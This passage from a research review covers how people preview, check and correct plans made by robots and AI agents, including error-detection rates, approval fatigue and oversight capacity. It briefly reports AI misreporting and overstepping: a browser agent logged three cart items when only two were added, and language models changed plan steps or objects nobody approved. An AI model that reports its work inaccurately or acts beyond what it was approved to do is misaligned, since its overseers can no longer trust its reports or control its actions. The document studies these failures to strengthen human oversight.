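*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a strip of pictures. The software cuts out the objects in a picture of the kitchen so that the user can drag them. Moving an orange into a bowl adds a new picture to the strip, showing the kitchen as it should look after that step. Each picture highlights the object that moved and fades the others, which would help with the problem that Ge and colleagues' participant had. The user can also type a larger request, such as washing the dishes, and a language model adds the pictures for several steps at once. The strip then previews the model's plan.

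Pictures make it easy to spot a wrong object or place without coordinates. They show depth less clearly and don't show how the arm will move. An orange drawn over a bowl could be inside it or in front of it, so the software adds a caption to each picture.

Ten people gave instructions for four tasks in simulated kitchens, once by dragging objects in pictures and once by typing the steps. They took about 111 seconds per task with pictures and 364 with text. They left out 1.3 steps per task with pictures and 2.0 with text. The total number of errors didn't differ significantly, but their confidence that a robot would understand them was higher with pictures, at 6.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.7 for text.

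These participants were writing plans rather than reviewing them. Mahadevan and colleagues also describe the comparison as the best case for pictures and the worst case for text, because people had to type every step, whereas they would normally describe a task in broader terms. Participants found it hard to remember where everything was after several typed steps, and one compared it to "a game of blindfolded chess". This difficulty probably applies to review too, because someone reading a long text plan also has to keep track of the objects.

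The robot can't run pictures directly, so Mahadevan and colleagues had a language model convert finished strips into code. This succeeded in all 10 attempts at each of two simple tasks, 8 of 10 at a third and 7 of 10 at a fourth. In six attempts at the third task, the code also moved a second orange that stayed in place in the pictures, which a person checking only the pictures would not have caught.

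### SHRIMP: a list and a simulation together

Schroder and colleagues' system follows the usual review loop and shows the list of primitives beside a physics simulation. It first copies the objects on the real table into the simulation. After the language model writes a plan, the user plays all of it in the simulation and can then select single steps to see what each one does. To change the plan, the user can reword the request, add or reorder steps, or change a setting. While the user edits a position, a red arrow marks it in the simulation.

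Before the user sees a plan, software checks it for three kinds of error and repairs any it finds. If a grasp would miss its object, the software substitutes the object's tracked position. If the two grippers would come too close to each other, it adds a step that moves one of them away, which probably explains the two extra movements in the plan for clearing the table. If an arm or the object it holds would hit something else, the software raises the path. These checks cover errors that software can define in terms of distances. The user still has to find other errors, such as a cup that goes to the wrong side of the bowl or a step they wanted that the model left out.

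#### The study

The 35 participants used three versions of the interface, in varying order. The full version had everything described above. The plan-only version showed the main steps and the arms and objects they used, but participants couldn't open the steps, play them one at a time or edit their settings. The no-plan version showed no steps and allowed only rewording. Each participant had one of three tasks: setting a table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing a table. They answered questionnaires after each version.

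Participants felt more in control with the full version than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and rated the robot as more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Both differences were statistically significant, but they were only about a third of the standard deviation of participants' answers. Twenty-two participants said the editing features gave them more control, and some found it easier to enter a position than to describe it.

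The full version also took more effort, with an average score of 37.9 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 29.9 for the plan-only version. Participants revised their plans 6.88 times on average with the full version, 3.80 times with plan only and 3.68 times with no plan. The extra revisions did not significantly raise task success. Usability was below average for all three versions and did not differ significantly between them.

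Schroder and colleagues show the trial times only in a chart and don't give numerical averages. They report that the model could take up to a minute and a half to write a plan, especially when the request was longer than 100 words. At that speed, six new plans would take nine of the ten minutes allowed for planning. Participants could avoid the wait by changing a position by hand, but some who had trouble placing objects kept rewording their requests instead. Schroder and colleagues suggest that people who think of a position as "next to the bowl" may not know which number to change.

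#### What the results support

Showing only the main steps did not significantly improve control or transparency compared with showing nothing. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. This is plausible, but the plan-only version also did not differ significantly from the full version on either measure. Its true effect could lie anywhere between showing nothing and the full version, and 35 people may be too few to tell where. The full version also let people open the steps, play them one by one and edit them, so we can't tell from this study which of these features helped.

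Every version included the simulation, so the study doesn't test whether a physics simulation helps people review a plan. Even participants with no visible plan watched the simulated robot carry out their request and could see if a cup missed the bin. This may have made the list look less useful than it would be as the only preview.

Workload increased significantly only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant who cleared the table said that the editing features seemed unnecessary because the positions were already right. It would make sense to hide the settings for simple jobs and offer them when a plan needs more work, and Schroder and colleagues recommend introducing the details gradually. However, the evidence for a difference between tasks is weak. Each person did only one task, so about 12 people did each, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in workload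 on the two harder tasks.

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) comes closer to testing whether showing people a plan leads to a better one. In its system, Polaris, users state goals and a planner works out the steps. Some participants could also see the resulting plan, and they tended to produce better plans, but the paper calls for further investigation before accepting its hypotheses. People who were more familiar with robots also made better plans, which made it harder to isolate the display's effect. Among participants who had the display, those who used it more reported that the outcome matched their expectations better. Using the display may have caused this, or more careful people may have used it more.

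Schroder and colleagues gave participants a transparency questionnaire with statements to agree or disagree with, such as "The robot's behavior is predictable". They did not plant known errors in any of the plans, so the study can't show how many bad plans participants would have caught.

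## How well people spot errors in a previewed plan

Researchers have to mix plans with known errors among good ones to measure how many bad plans reviewers catch. Rosen and colleagues did this with robot arm movements, some of which hit something, and a student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden did it with a robot that stacks cubes. Most research on people who approve one machine plan after another comes from studies of aircraft cockpits and, more recently, of software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer).

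### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

A reviewer can approve a bad plan or reject a good one. The hit rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejects every plan has a hit rate of 100 per cent but also rejects every good plan.

Accuracy is the share of all plans that the reviewer judges correctly. It counts both approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one as mistakes, but it depends on how many of the plans are bad. If 5 plans in 100 are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is 95 per cent accurate but catches none of the bad ones.

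Psychologists avoid this problem with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people pick out faint signals. In this theory, each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it looks. Bad plans look worse on average, but the impressions vary, so the good and bad plans form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects every plan that looks worse than some threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

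d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 84 per cent of the bad plans and 16 per cent of the good ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who guesses rejects bad and good plans at the same rate, so has a d′ of 0.

Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell good plans from bad ones. If the reviewer with a d′ of 2 became strict enough to catch 98 per cent of the bad plans, they would also reject about half of the good ones.

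### Judging whether a path will collide

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 novices, aged 20 to 55, to judge whether each of 14 movements of a Baxter robot's arm would hit the blocks covering a table. The participants didn't know that exactly half of the movements did. The researchers recorded the movements in advance so that everyone judged the same ones, and arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any single viewpoint.

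Each participant judged all 14 movements, in random order, with each of three interfaces. The headset and the monitor both showed each movement as a trail of ghost arms while the real arm stayed still. The third interface had no preview, so participants watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit something.

| | Headset | Monitor | Stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
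| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| d′ | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Average time to judge a path | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

Participants averaged about 8.4 correct answers out of 14 with the stop button, 9.2 with the monitor and 10.6 with the headset, compared with about 7 expected from guessing. Even with the headset, they made more than three mistakes on average. The headset's advantage over the monitor was statistically significant for accuracy, d′ and time.

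The 2019 article gives the gain in accuracy as 15 per cent, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is 10 percentage points. The first version of the study, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), reports the same average accuracies and times but gives the gains as 16 per cent in accuracy and 62 per cent in time. The 62 per cent figure seems to come from dividing the 7.4 seconds saved by the headset's time. Dividing by the monitor's time, the usual way to calculate a reduction, gives the 38 per cent in the 2019 article.

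The monitor was not significantly better than the stop button on either accuracy or d′, although the order of the tasks should have favoured it. Everyone used the stop button first, so by the time they saw the previews they had practised on the same 14 movements and may have seen some end in a collision. The difference in accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.065), so a larger study might find a small advantage. The two tasks also differ, since someone with a stop button has to decide at the arm's pace. Even if the two are equally accurate, a person at a monitor can reject a path before the arm moves.

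Participants felt least able to predict collisions when using the monitor, although they scored slightly higher with it than with the stop button. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the mismatch between ratings and scores is a reason to count people's mistakes instead of relying on their ratings of a preview.

Accuracy also varied more between participants with the headset than with the other interfaces. The researchers don't explain this, but the HoloLens had faults besides drift that could have affected some people more than others. It could draw graphics only in a small part of the wearer's view, and it didn't hide a virtual arm behind a real object. A virtual arm passing behind a tower of blocks would therefore appear in front of it, making it harder to tell a safe path from a collision. Walking to the side would help, but it would take a few seconds.

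Rosen and colleagues told participants to be both quick and accurate but didn't penalise mistakes, and they suggest repeating the test in situations where mistakes have real consequences. They report accuracy and d′ but not hit and false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell whether most errors were missed collisions or reports of collisions that weren't there.

People who build robots also use previews to look for errors. In *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*, Ikeda and Szafir had 24 roboticists program a wheeled robot to find and approach a printed code. Each used either RViz, a flat view from above, or a HoloLens to debug their programs. Drawings of the planned waypoints helped them connect their code with the robot's behaviour, but clutter made the important information harder to find. The study was qualitative, so it can't show which display exposes the most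 errors.

### Planted faults in a stacking task

For a master's thesis at Chalmers, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, Gad (2024) tested a wider range of faults. A headset showed a virtual arm that was supposed to place a blue cube in a marked position and then stack a red cube on it. A block of text described each action before the arm began it. The cubes on the table were real and the virtual arm could not move them, so coloured slabs showed where each cube would have ended up.

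Each participant judged ten runs. Three were the same correct run, and the other seven contained faults of four kinds:

- In two runs, the arm did something different from what the text described, such as picking up the red cube when the text named the blue one.
- In two, the gripper failed, either by dropping the blue cube early or by never closing.
- In two, the software had the wrong position for a cube or for its destination.
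- In one, the plan had no step for grasping the blue cube, so the arm went through the motions without it.

The thesis reports that participants identified the failures in 97 per cent of cases and were equally good at naming the exact fault. But the study had only four participants, who made 28 judgements of faulty runs and 12 of correct ones. One mistake in 28 would give 96 per cent, so the 97 per cent probably reflects one mistake in all 40 judgements.

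Nobody attempted the task without the display, so there was also no control group for the abstract's claim that users were "significantly more successful" in understanding the robot's intentions. Participants said they probably would have missed the faults without the written plan and the replay button, but this was a guess, since they never tried the task that way. They had also seen a correct run beforehand, and most of the runs that followed were faulty.

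The result still shows that some faults are harder to spot than others. Almost every planted fault left a cube in the wrong place, which the slabs made visible at the end of the run. The hardest fault to spot was the arm stacking the blue cube on the red one, because the finished stack looked right at first glance. Participants had to replay the actions and compare them with the text to see that the order was wrong.

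Rosen and colleagues' participants had a harder task, because a path that causes a collision looks much like a safe one unless the viewer stands in the right place. This probably explains much of the gap between 76 and 97 per cent. A display can make a fault easier to catch by showing its consequence, but only if the software can work it out. *SHRIMP*, for example, shows the simulated cup landing beside the bin.

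### When most plans are good

In both experiments, at least half of the plans were bad. A robot that failed that often would be of little use in a kitchen, so a reviewer there would usually see good plans. The same d′ has different practical consequences when errors are rare.

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad, to a neutral reviewer, whose threshold is halfway between the two bell curves. The reviewer's hit rate is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point d′/2 standard deviations above its centre, and the false-alarm rate is the remainder. For the headset, d′/2 is 0.895, so the hit rate is 81.5 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 18.5 per cent. The reviewer would catch about 41 of the 50 bad plans and wrongly stop about 176 of the 950 good ones.

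| Reviewer | Bad plans caught (of 50) | Good plans stopped (of 950) | Stopped plans that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, d′ 1.79, neutral | 41 | 176 | 19% |
| Monitor, d′ 0.94, neutral | 34 | 303 | 10% |
| d′ 1.79, strict | 48 | 460 | 9% |
| d′ 1.79, lenient | 26 | 38 | 40% |

Even with the headset, about four out of five rejections would be mistakes. The review would still reduce the share of bad plans among those the robot carried out, from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent with the headset and 2.4 per cent with the monitor.

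The last two rows show reviewers who are as good at telling good plans from bad ones as the neutral headset user but have different thresholds. The strict one catches nearly every bad plan but stops almost half of the good ones. The lenient one rarely stops a good plan but misses nearly half of the bad ones. The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. With 19 good plans for every bad one, the neutral threshold is best only if missing a bad plan is 19 times as bad as stopping a good one. A stricter threshold makes sense if the arm might hit a person, and a more lenient one if it might only knock over an empty plastic cup.

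These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.79 who favoured neither answer would be right 81 per cent of the time when half of the plans are bad, but participants with the headset were right only 76 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from averaging over people of very different ability, and some could come from participants who leaned toward one answer.

The calculation also assumes that people judge plans the same way whether errors are rare or common. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, suggest that they don't. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become more willing to conclude that nothing is there. A reviewer of robot plans who did the same would move from the neutral row of the table toward the lenient one. The review would seem to go more smoothly because fewer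 good plans were stopped, but more of the bad plans would get through.

### Pilots who had to give consent

Airline pilots have for decades approved machine plans before they are carried out, a practice known in aviation as management by consent. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation proceed. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation.

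The pilots were trained professionals and every descent contained an error, so neither inexperience nor rare errors can explain the misses. The type of conflict mattered a great deal. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation. It might break a regulation or tell the crew to descend to an altitude above their present one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing less, doing more or doing it differently.

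Pilots were particularly bad at spotting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson gives an example in *Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, the computer assumes the plane will approach from another direction and deletes the altitude restrictions the pilot had entered for the descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow the restrictions. Pilots quite often don't realise they have been deleted.

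A robot's plan can include actions the user did not ask for. Suppose the user asks the robot to put the cup in the box, and the plan also moves the bowl to the edge of the table to make room. A user who checks that the cup reaches the box may never look at the bowl. If the display marked every object the plan would move, the user would not have to think of checking the bowl.

Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. People can notice a departure from what they expected only if they expected something specific. This also affects people reviewing a robot's plan, since someone who has never thought about how an arm should reach around a bowl has nothing to compare the path with.

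In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor error detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The result for low trust suggests that too much trust is not the only reason people miss a machine's errors. Telling users to be suspicious of a robot may therefore do little to help them find its mistakes.

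Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the plane climbed unexpectedly, some responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. If the same is true of robots, users who set each goal by hand, as in the Baxter system, may review plans better than users who type a short request and leave the details to a language model. None of the robot studies described so far compared the two groups.

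According to research that Olson reviews, people under time pressure use less of the available information or use it more superficially, and tend to stay with one strategy. This matters when choosing between approval and veto, because a robot that acts unless vetoed puts its reviewer under time pressure on every plan.

### Checking the work of software agents

Software agents raise many of the same questions as robots, and recent studies have looked at how well people supervise them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Washington studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan before it starts and must approve any action that can't be undone. The researchers first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use it for three tasks at once.

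Despite these controls, people working with the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the incorrect pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

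The team then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work and had 12 people judge whether its answers were correct. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task reasonably, so a sensible process can apparently persuade people to accept a bad result. The same could happen with a robot's task plan, since its wording doesn't show whether a position is wrong.

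A final study, again with 12 people, tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster than with the original display. Their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, more confidence with similar accuracy is a warning for preview designers, because users would probably describe such an interface as an improvement.

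A robot preview could also list the assumptions behind the plan. For a plan to clear the table, the display might show that "the cup" means the blue one and that the box is the open one by the window. The user could check these assumptions in a few seconds, and a drawn path or a list of steps does not show them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied how visible errors were. Their 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

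This fits the contrast between the two robot experiments, in which people noticed a cube in the wrong place more easily than an elbow that would clip a block. It also means that automatic checks can affect how closely people review a plan. If software has found no collisions, the user might reasonably look less carefully. The remaining errors will be ones the software can't detect, such as a collision with an object its cameras missed.

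Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it properly. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started paying attention again only after an AI tool had cited an article that didn't exist. These accounts suggest that a good record makes reviewers less careful, and that they may not start checking again until they see an error, which with a robot arm might be a broken bowl.

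Several writers now call the result of constant prompting "approval fatigue". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying close attention to them. It also notes that each approval takes a lot of work, because the user has to remember the agent's goal, its earlier actions and its remaining steps. A person reviewing a single arm movement has much less to remember than one halfway through a plan of 27 movements.

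Nobody seems to have measured how quickly reviewers of agents tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect for coding agents, using 125 sample actions and language models that stand in for human reviewers. The shape of its fatigue curve is an assumption, and the paper describes a study with real reviewers as the obvious next step. A similar study with robots would need to plant a few bad plans in a long series of good ones and record how the share that reviewers catch changes from the first hour to the last.

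## Vetoing, editing and re-prompting a plan

Vetoing a previewed plan does little to help the planner avoid the same fault in the next one, because a veto conveys only that the plan is unacceptable. A virtual block placed over a bowl also conveys the reason. Corrections that carry more information usually take longer to enter, and they give the user more ways to introduce a new mistake.

### Vetoing and asking again

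When a user of the Baxter system vetoes a path and asks for another, the system makes a new random attempt, which is as likely to hit the bowl as the first.

Rejecting a path and asking for another works well if most of the paths the planner might return are good. Suppose the user rejects 81.5 per cent of bad paths and 18.5 per cent of good ones, as the neutral headset reviewer did in the earlier calculation. If half of the paths hit the bowl, the user will look at two on average, and 18.5 per cent of the approved paths will hit the bowl. If nine in ten hit it, the user will look at about four, which takes some 48 seconds at 12 seconds each, and two thirds of the approved paths will be bad. Every new path is another chance to miss a collision, so someone who has rejected several paths for the same reason would do better to change the goal or the model of the scene.

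Rosen and colleagues also consider rejecting good paths a serious problem, because each false alarm slows down the work that people share with robots.

### Choosing among candidates

A planner can also offer several plans at once, so that the user's choice shows what they prefer. Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012), in *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, tested this against three other ways of sharing control of a grasp between a person and a robot. The 48 participants controlled a PR2, a two-armed mobile robot, from a computer with no direct view of it. Each used one method and had ten minutes per scene to pick up as many objects as possible from a cluttered table, the same table with six fragile-looking vases, and a small, full shelf.

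| Method | What the person does | What the software does | Objects grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Drags the real gripper all the way to the object | Follows the mouse in real time | 3.7 |
| Waypoint following | Places a virtual gripper and approves each position | Moves straight there, if the arm can reach | 3.1 |
| Grasp execution | Places a virtual gripper at the final grasp | Plans a path around obstacles | 6.2 |
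| Grasp planning | Clicks near an object, then picks or adjusts a suggested grasp | Suggests grasps and plans the path | 6.1 |

The counts are averages per round, adjusted for experience with video games. The large gain in grasps came with the motion planner. People who previewed and approved each waypoint grasped no more objects than people who steered the arm directly, probably because the virtual gripper showed only where the movement would end, so they had to foresee any collision on the way themselves. The two methods with a motion planner also led to fewer major collisions than direct control, even though the planner itself caused seven.

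The suggested grasps gave no measurable benefit over the planner alone, and on the shelf people did better without them. Each suggestion turned green if the arm could get there without a collision and red if it couldn't. The check did not cover whether the object would stay in the gripper or whether the gripper would hit something beside it. Some participants still relied on the green suggestions, including one who said, "I executed without fully verifying and the grasp failed." Others adjusted a good suggestion into a bad grasp. Grasp planners have improved since 2012, so the suggestions would probably be better now, but a colour that covers only some of the possible faults could still mislead people.

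### Moving the goal

If none of the candidates is right, the user can set the goal directly. In *ERUPT*, the user drags the virtual gripper to a new place or turns the virtual joints one at a time, then presses a button to make that position the goal. When the user drags the gripper, the headset uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that put it at the chosen place and angle. Once the goal is set, the planner searches from scratch, so even parts of the path the user was happy with can change.

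People often place goals where the arm can't go. In *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021), participants who set waypoints on a monitor sometimes put them so close to the robot that the arm ran into itself, or too far away for it to reach. Systems usually refuse such goals. Leeper and colleagues' virtual gripper turned red at such a goal, and the user could not confirm it. *ERUPT*'s error codes give a novice little idea of what to move.

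The software can also correct the goal. *Spatial Computing and Intuitive Interaction* (2022) describes a seven-person test of automatic correction for hand-placed goals. In its example, the user places a ball halfway through a desk and the software moves it to a valid position. The correction was expected to save time but make control feel less natural. Because the correction moves the goal, the user needs to see the new position before approving the plan.

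### Dragging waypoints

A new goal changes where the arm ends up, but the fault may be in the middle of the path. *ERUPT* has no way to edit a path once the planner has returned it, though its developers would like to add one. *What You See Is (not) What You Get* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality system that lets the user edit the path. The system builds a virtual copy of the table from the objects its cameras detect. When the user asks for an object to be moved, the virtual arm moves it and leaves a trail of waypoints. The user can send the movement to the real robot, or reset the virtual arm, drag some of the waypoints and run the edited movement in virtual reality.

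That second run matters because an edit can break an otherwise sound plan. The arm with two 40-centimetre links, for example, can reach only 80 centimetres from its shoulder. A waypoint 60 centimetres out from the shoulder and 35 above it is about 69 centimetres away, within reach. If the user raises the waypoint by 20 centimetres to clear the bowl, it is 81 centimetres away, and the arm can't reach it. If the user drags it sideways instead, the gripper avoids the bowl, but the path before and after the waypoint now crosses a part of the table that the old path avoided, where there may be a glass. The elbow also moves to a position the user did not choose.

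Having many waypoints can make a path harder to reshape. Wang and colleagues' tablet app represents each recorded movement with 20 waypoints, which the user can move before replaying the path. On a 60-centimetre path, the waypoints are about 3 centimetres apart. If the arm moves straight between them, lifting a single waypoint by 10 centimetres creates a spike, and the user has to lift several of its neighbours to make a smooth arch.

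In *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (Thoo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), the user of a smartphone app places a handful of keypoints, which look like transparent grippers, and a planner joins them with a curve that it redraws after each change. The user can replace a keypoint with an ellipsoid whose shape sets how far the arm may stray in each direction. The planner can then follow the path closely at the grasp and more loosely in mid-air. The planner doesn't avoid obstacles. Users can mark them with red boxes in the scene, but they have to steer the path around the boxes themselves.

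Eighteen people used the app to have a robot arm pull a cylindrical peg out of a board and drop it into a box. In the online condition, they steered the real arm from the phone. In the offline condition, they had five minutes to set keypoints in a virtual copy of the workspace on another table, and then the real robot ran the path. If the attempt failed, they had one more minute to adjust the path. All 18 succeeded online and 13 offline, and the offline method took significantly longer.

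This comparison isn't a fair test of previewing, because the offline group couldn't see the real peg while planning. They had trouble telling when the gripper was centred over the virtual peg or when the peg was above the box. Participants who moved around to look from several sides were faster and more accurate. A preview drawn over the real board might have helped, but it would not have fixed a problem with dragging: when the direction of movement pointed toward or away from the viewer, a tiny finger movement could move the arm a long way. Thoo and colleagues suggest switching off dragging along an axis that points at the screen, which would also encourage users to walk to a better viewpoint. Only 7 of the 18 participants said they would use the app to program a robot, and the others worried mostly about its accuracy.

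The virtual-reality system has even less evidence supporting it. Wozniak and colleagues proposed a 50-person study, but they planned to switch off path editing and test only how people correct missed objects.

### Adding what the robot missed

If the planner's model of the scene is missing a bowl, dragging a waypoint fixes only the displayed path, unless the robot also learns from the edit. Adding the bowl to the model fixes later plans too. When an *ERUPT* user places a virtual obstacle, the headset sends each change to MoveIt's model of the scene. A new cube takes about 0.04 seconds to register, while a detailed model made of 20,000 triangles takes about 1.7 seconds. The user can also load boxes around the furniture from the headset's scan of the room.

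A virtual block protects the bowl only if it is in the right place. *ERUPT* supports only static obstacles, so if somebody moves the bowl, the block stays behind and no longer protects it. A block that is too big can leave the planner with no path. A solid block also fills the inside of the bowl, so a later request to put a spoon in it would probably fail. *ERUPT*'s developers measured the software's speed but haven't run a user study, so nobody knows how often its users would make these mistakes.

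Wozniak and colleagues let the user choose a model of the missing object from a menu and place it on a camera picture of the real table. The user can also move the arm so that its camera sees the table from another angle. If the software then detects the object, it adds the object automatically.

Hoang and colleagues have the best evidence on placing virtual obstacles. Their 13 participants programmed an arm to smooth a sheet of material by setting eight waypoints. While the arm worked, they put a toolbox in the same workspace, guarded it with a virtual block, and went to scan a code nearby. They did this once with a HoloLens 2 headset and once with RViz on a monitor. With the monitor, they put blocks in the wrong places, and the robot hit the objects the blocks should have protected. The experimenter had to stop the robot one or two times per participant on average with the monitor, and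 never with the headset.

Better placement can't explain all of that difference, because the headset version also put a virtual cylinder around the wearer that moved with them, and the planner steered around it. People at the monitor had no such protection and sometimes stood where the arm was about to go. Even with the headset, some participants wanted better depth perception and boxes that were easier to handle.

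If a barrier such as the moving cylinder blocks the path while the arm is moving, the arm stops, the planner finds another route, and the arm continues along it without the user reviewing the new route. This is probably the right choice when a person is in the way, but the user's approval then covers the waypoints and barriers, not the path itself.

### Changing a number

Typing a new value into a step's settings is the most exact correction. If the user changes a release point from 0.00 to 0.10, the gripper opens 10 centimetres further along that axis and the other steps stay the same. This can be a disadvantage when several steps need the same correction. The plan for putting two cups and a bowl in a bin had three release points, all above the same spot. If the bin is 10 centimetres away from where the camera located it, the user has to correct all three, and an object could land on the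 table if they miss one.

The user also has to know which number to change, and the editing tools in Schroder and colleagues' study did not significantly raise task success.

### Saying it in words

A spoken correction can carry the most information, since the user can give a reason as well as an instruction. Software then has to translate it into a change of plan. Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, show how much depends on the translation. Their system watches one video of a person doing a task and produces a behaviour tree, with a series of positions for the object in the robot's hand. The user then corrects the plan by talking to it:

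1. The software turns each numerical position into three labels: the nearest named point on the other object, such as "right rim", a height ("above", "touching" or "below"), and a rotation to the nearest 45 degrees.
2. The user reads the labelled tree on a screen and speaks a request into a microphone.
3. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrites the labels or adds steps, and the user reviews the new tree.
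4. Once the user is satisfied, the software converts the labels back into numbers and the robot moves.

In one trial, the video analysis had put the spout of a jug below the rim of a glass, and the robot knocked the jug into the glass. A researcher asked the system to pour without touching the glass and then tilt the jug back. The model changed "below" to "above", which the software converts to a height of 15 centimetres, and the pour succeeded. In another trial, the robot pressed a sponge against a tray with a force of more than 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object. The researcher explained that the task was to clean the tray with a sponge. The model corrected the heights and also made the arm less stiff, which the researcher had not mentioned.

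Ten other people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then started with a plan that cleaned only part of the tray and changed it to clean the whole tray. They made 24 spoken requests. They rated 4 of the results as only partly satisfactory, because the model had left out some of the changes or added others that nobody asked for. They rated 3 as unsatisfactory, restored the previous plan and tried again. Everyone ended up with a plan that cleaned the tray. The study didn't compare speaking with any other way of editing, so it can't show whether speaking was quicker than dragging points around a picture of the tray.

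Merlo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 20 requests to pour more or less water, and an experimenter judged that the system handled 17 of them properly. When asked "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", the model reduced the tilt, so the robot would have poured less water instead of more. The successful changes also varied. To pour less, the model sometimes reduced the tilt, sometimes shortened the pour and once removed a pouring step. As with *SHRIMP*, each new plan therefore needs its own review.

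The labels limit that review. Every height the model changes to "above" becomes 15 centimetres, so the user can't ask for 5 or tell from the label how far the water will fall. Merlo and colleagues suggest adding a simulator so that users can check the movement as well as the tree.

It is also hard to correct one part of a plan in words without changing the rest. Dragging a waypoint directly changes the path near it, but a language model may rewrite any part of the plan in response to one sentence. In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people replay a simulated robot's movement alongside the intended one and type corrections for each stage. They then answer a question about whether the robot "incorrectly updated parts of the task that were already correct". A display that marks changed steps would help here too.

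How quickly a system responds to a correction depends on how much the model has to write. Schroder and colleagues' system could take a minute and a half to produce a new plan. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that changes a movement already in progress, for example by speeding up while feeding someone. The movement changed an average of 1.7 seconds after the spoken request ended, and the language model took 1.3 seconds of that. This delay is short for a conversation, but an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels more than 40 centimetres in that time.

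### Suggesting which correction to make

Novices may not know whether to fix a failed plan by changing the goal, adding a waypoint or marking a missing obstacle. In the 2024 paper *Enhancing Non-Expert User Interaction with Robots*, Darboven, Takamido and Ota describe a system they built to help, called IRMCS. It shows a pick-and-place task as six boxes, which turn yellow, green or red as each step starts, succeeds or fails. When a step fails, the software searches the planner's log for keywords and suggests a remedy, such as resetting the robot, dragging the arm to a safe position or marking an obstacle by moving the gripper to three points around it.

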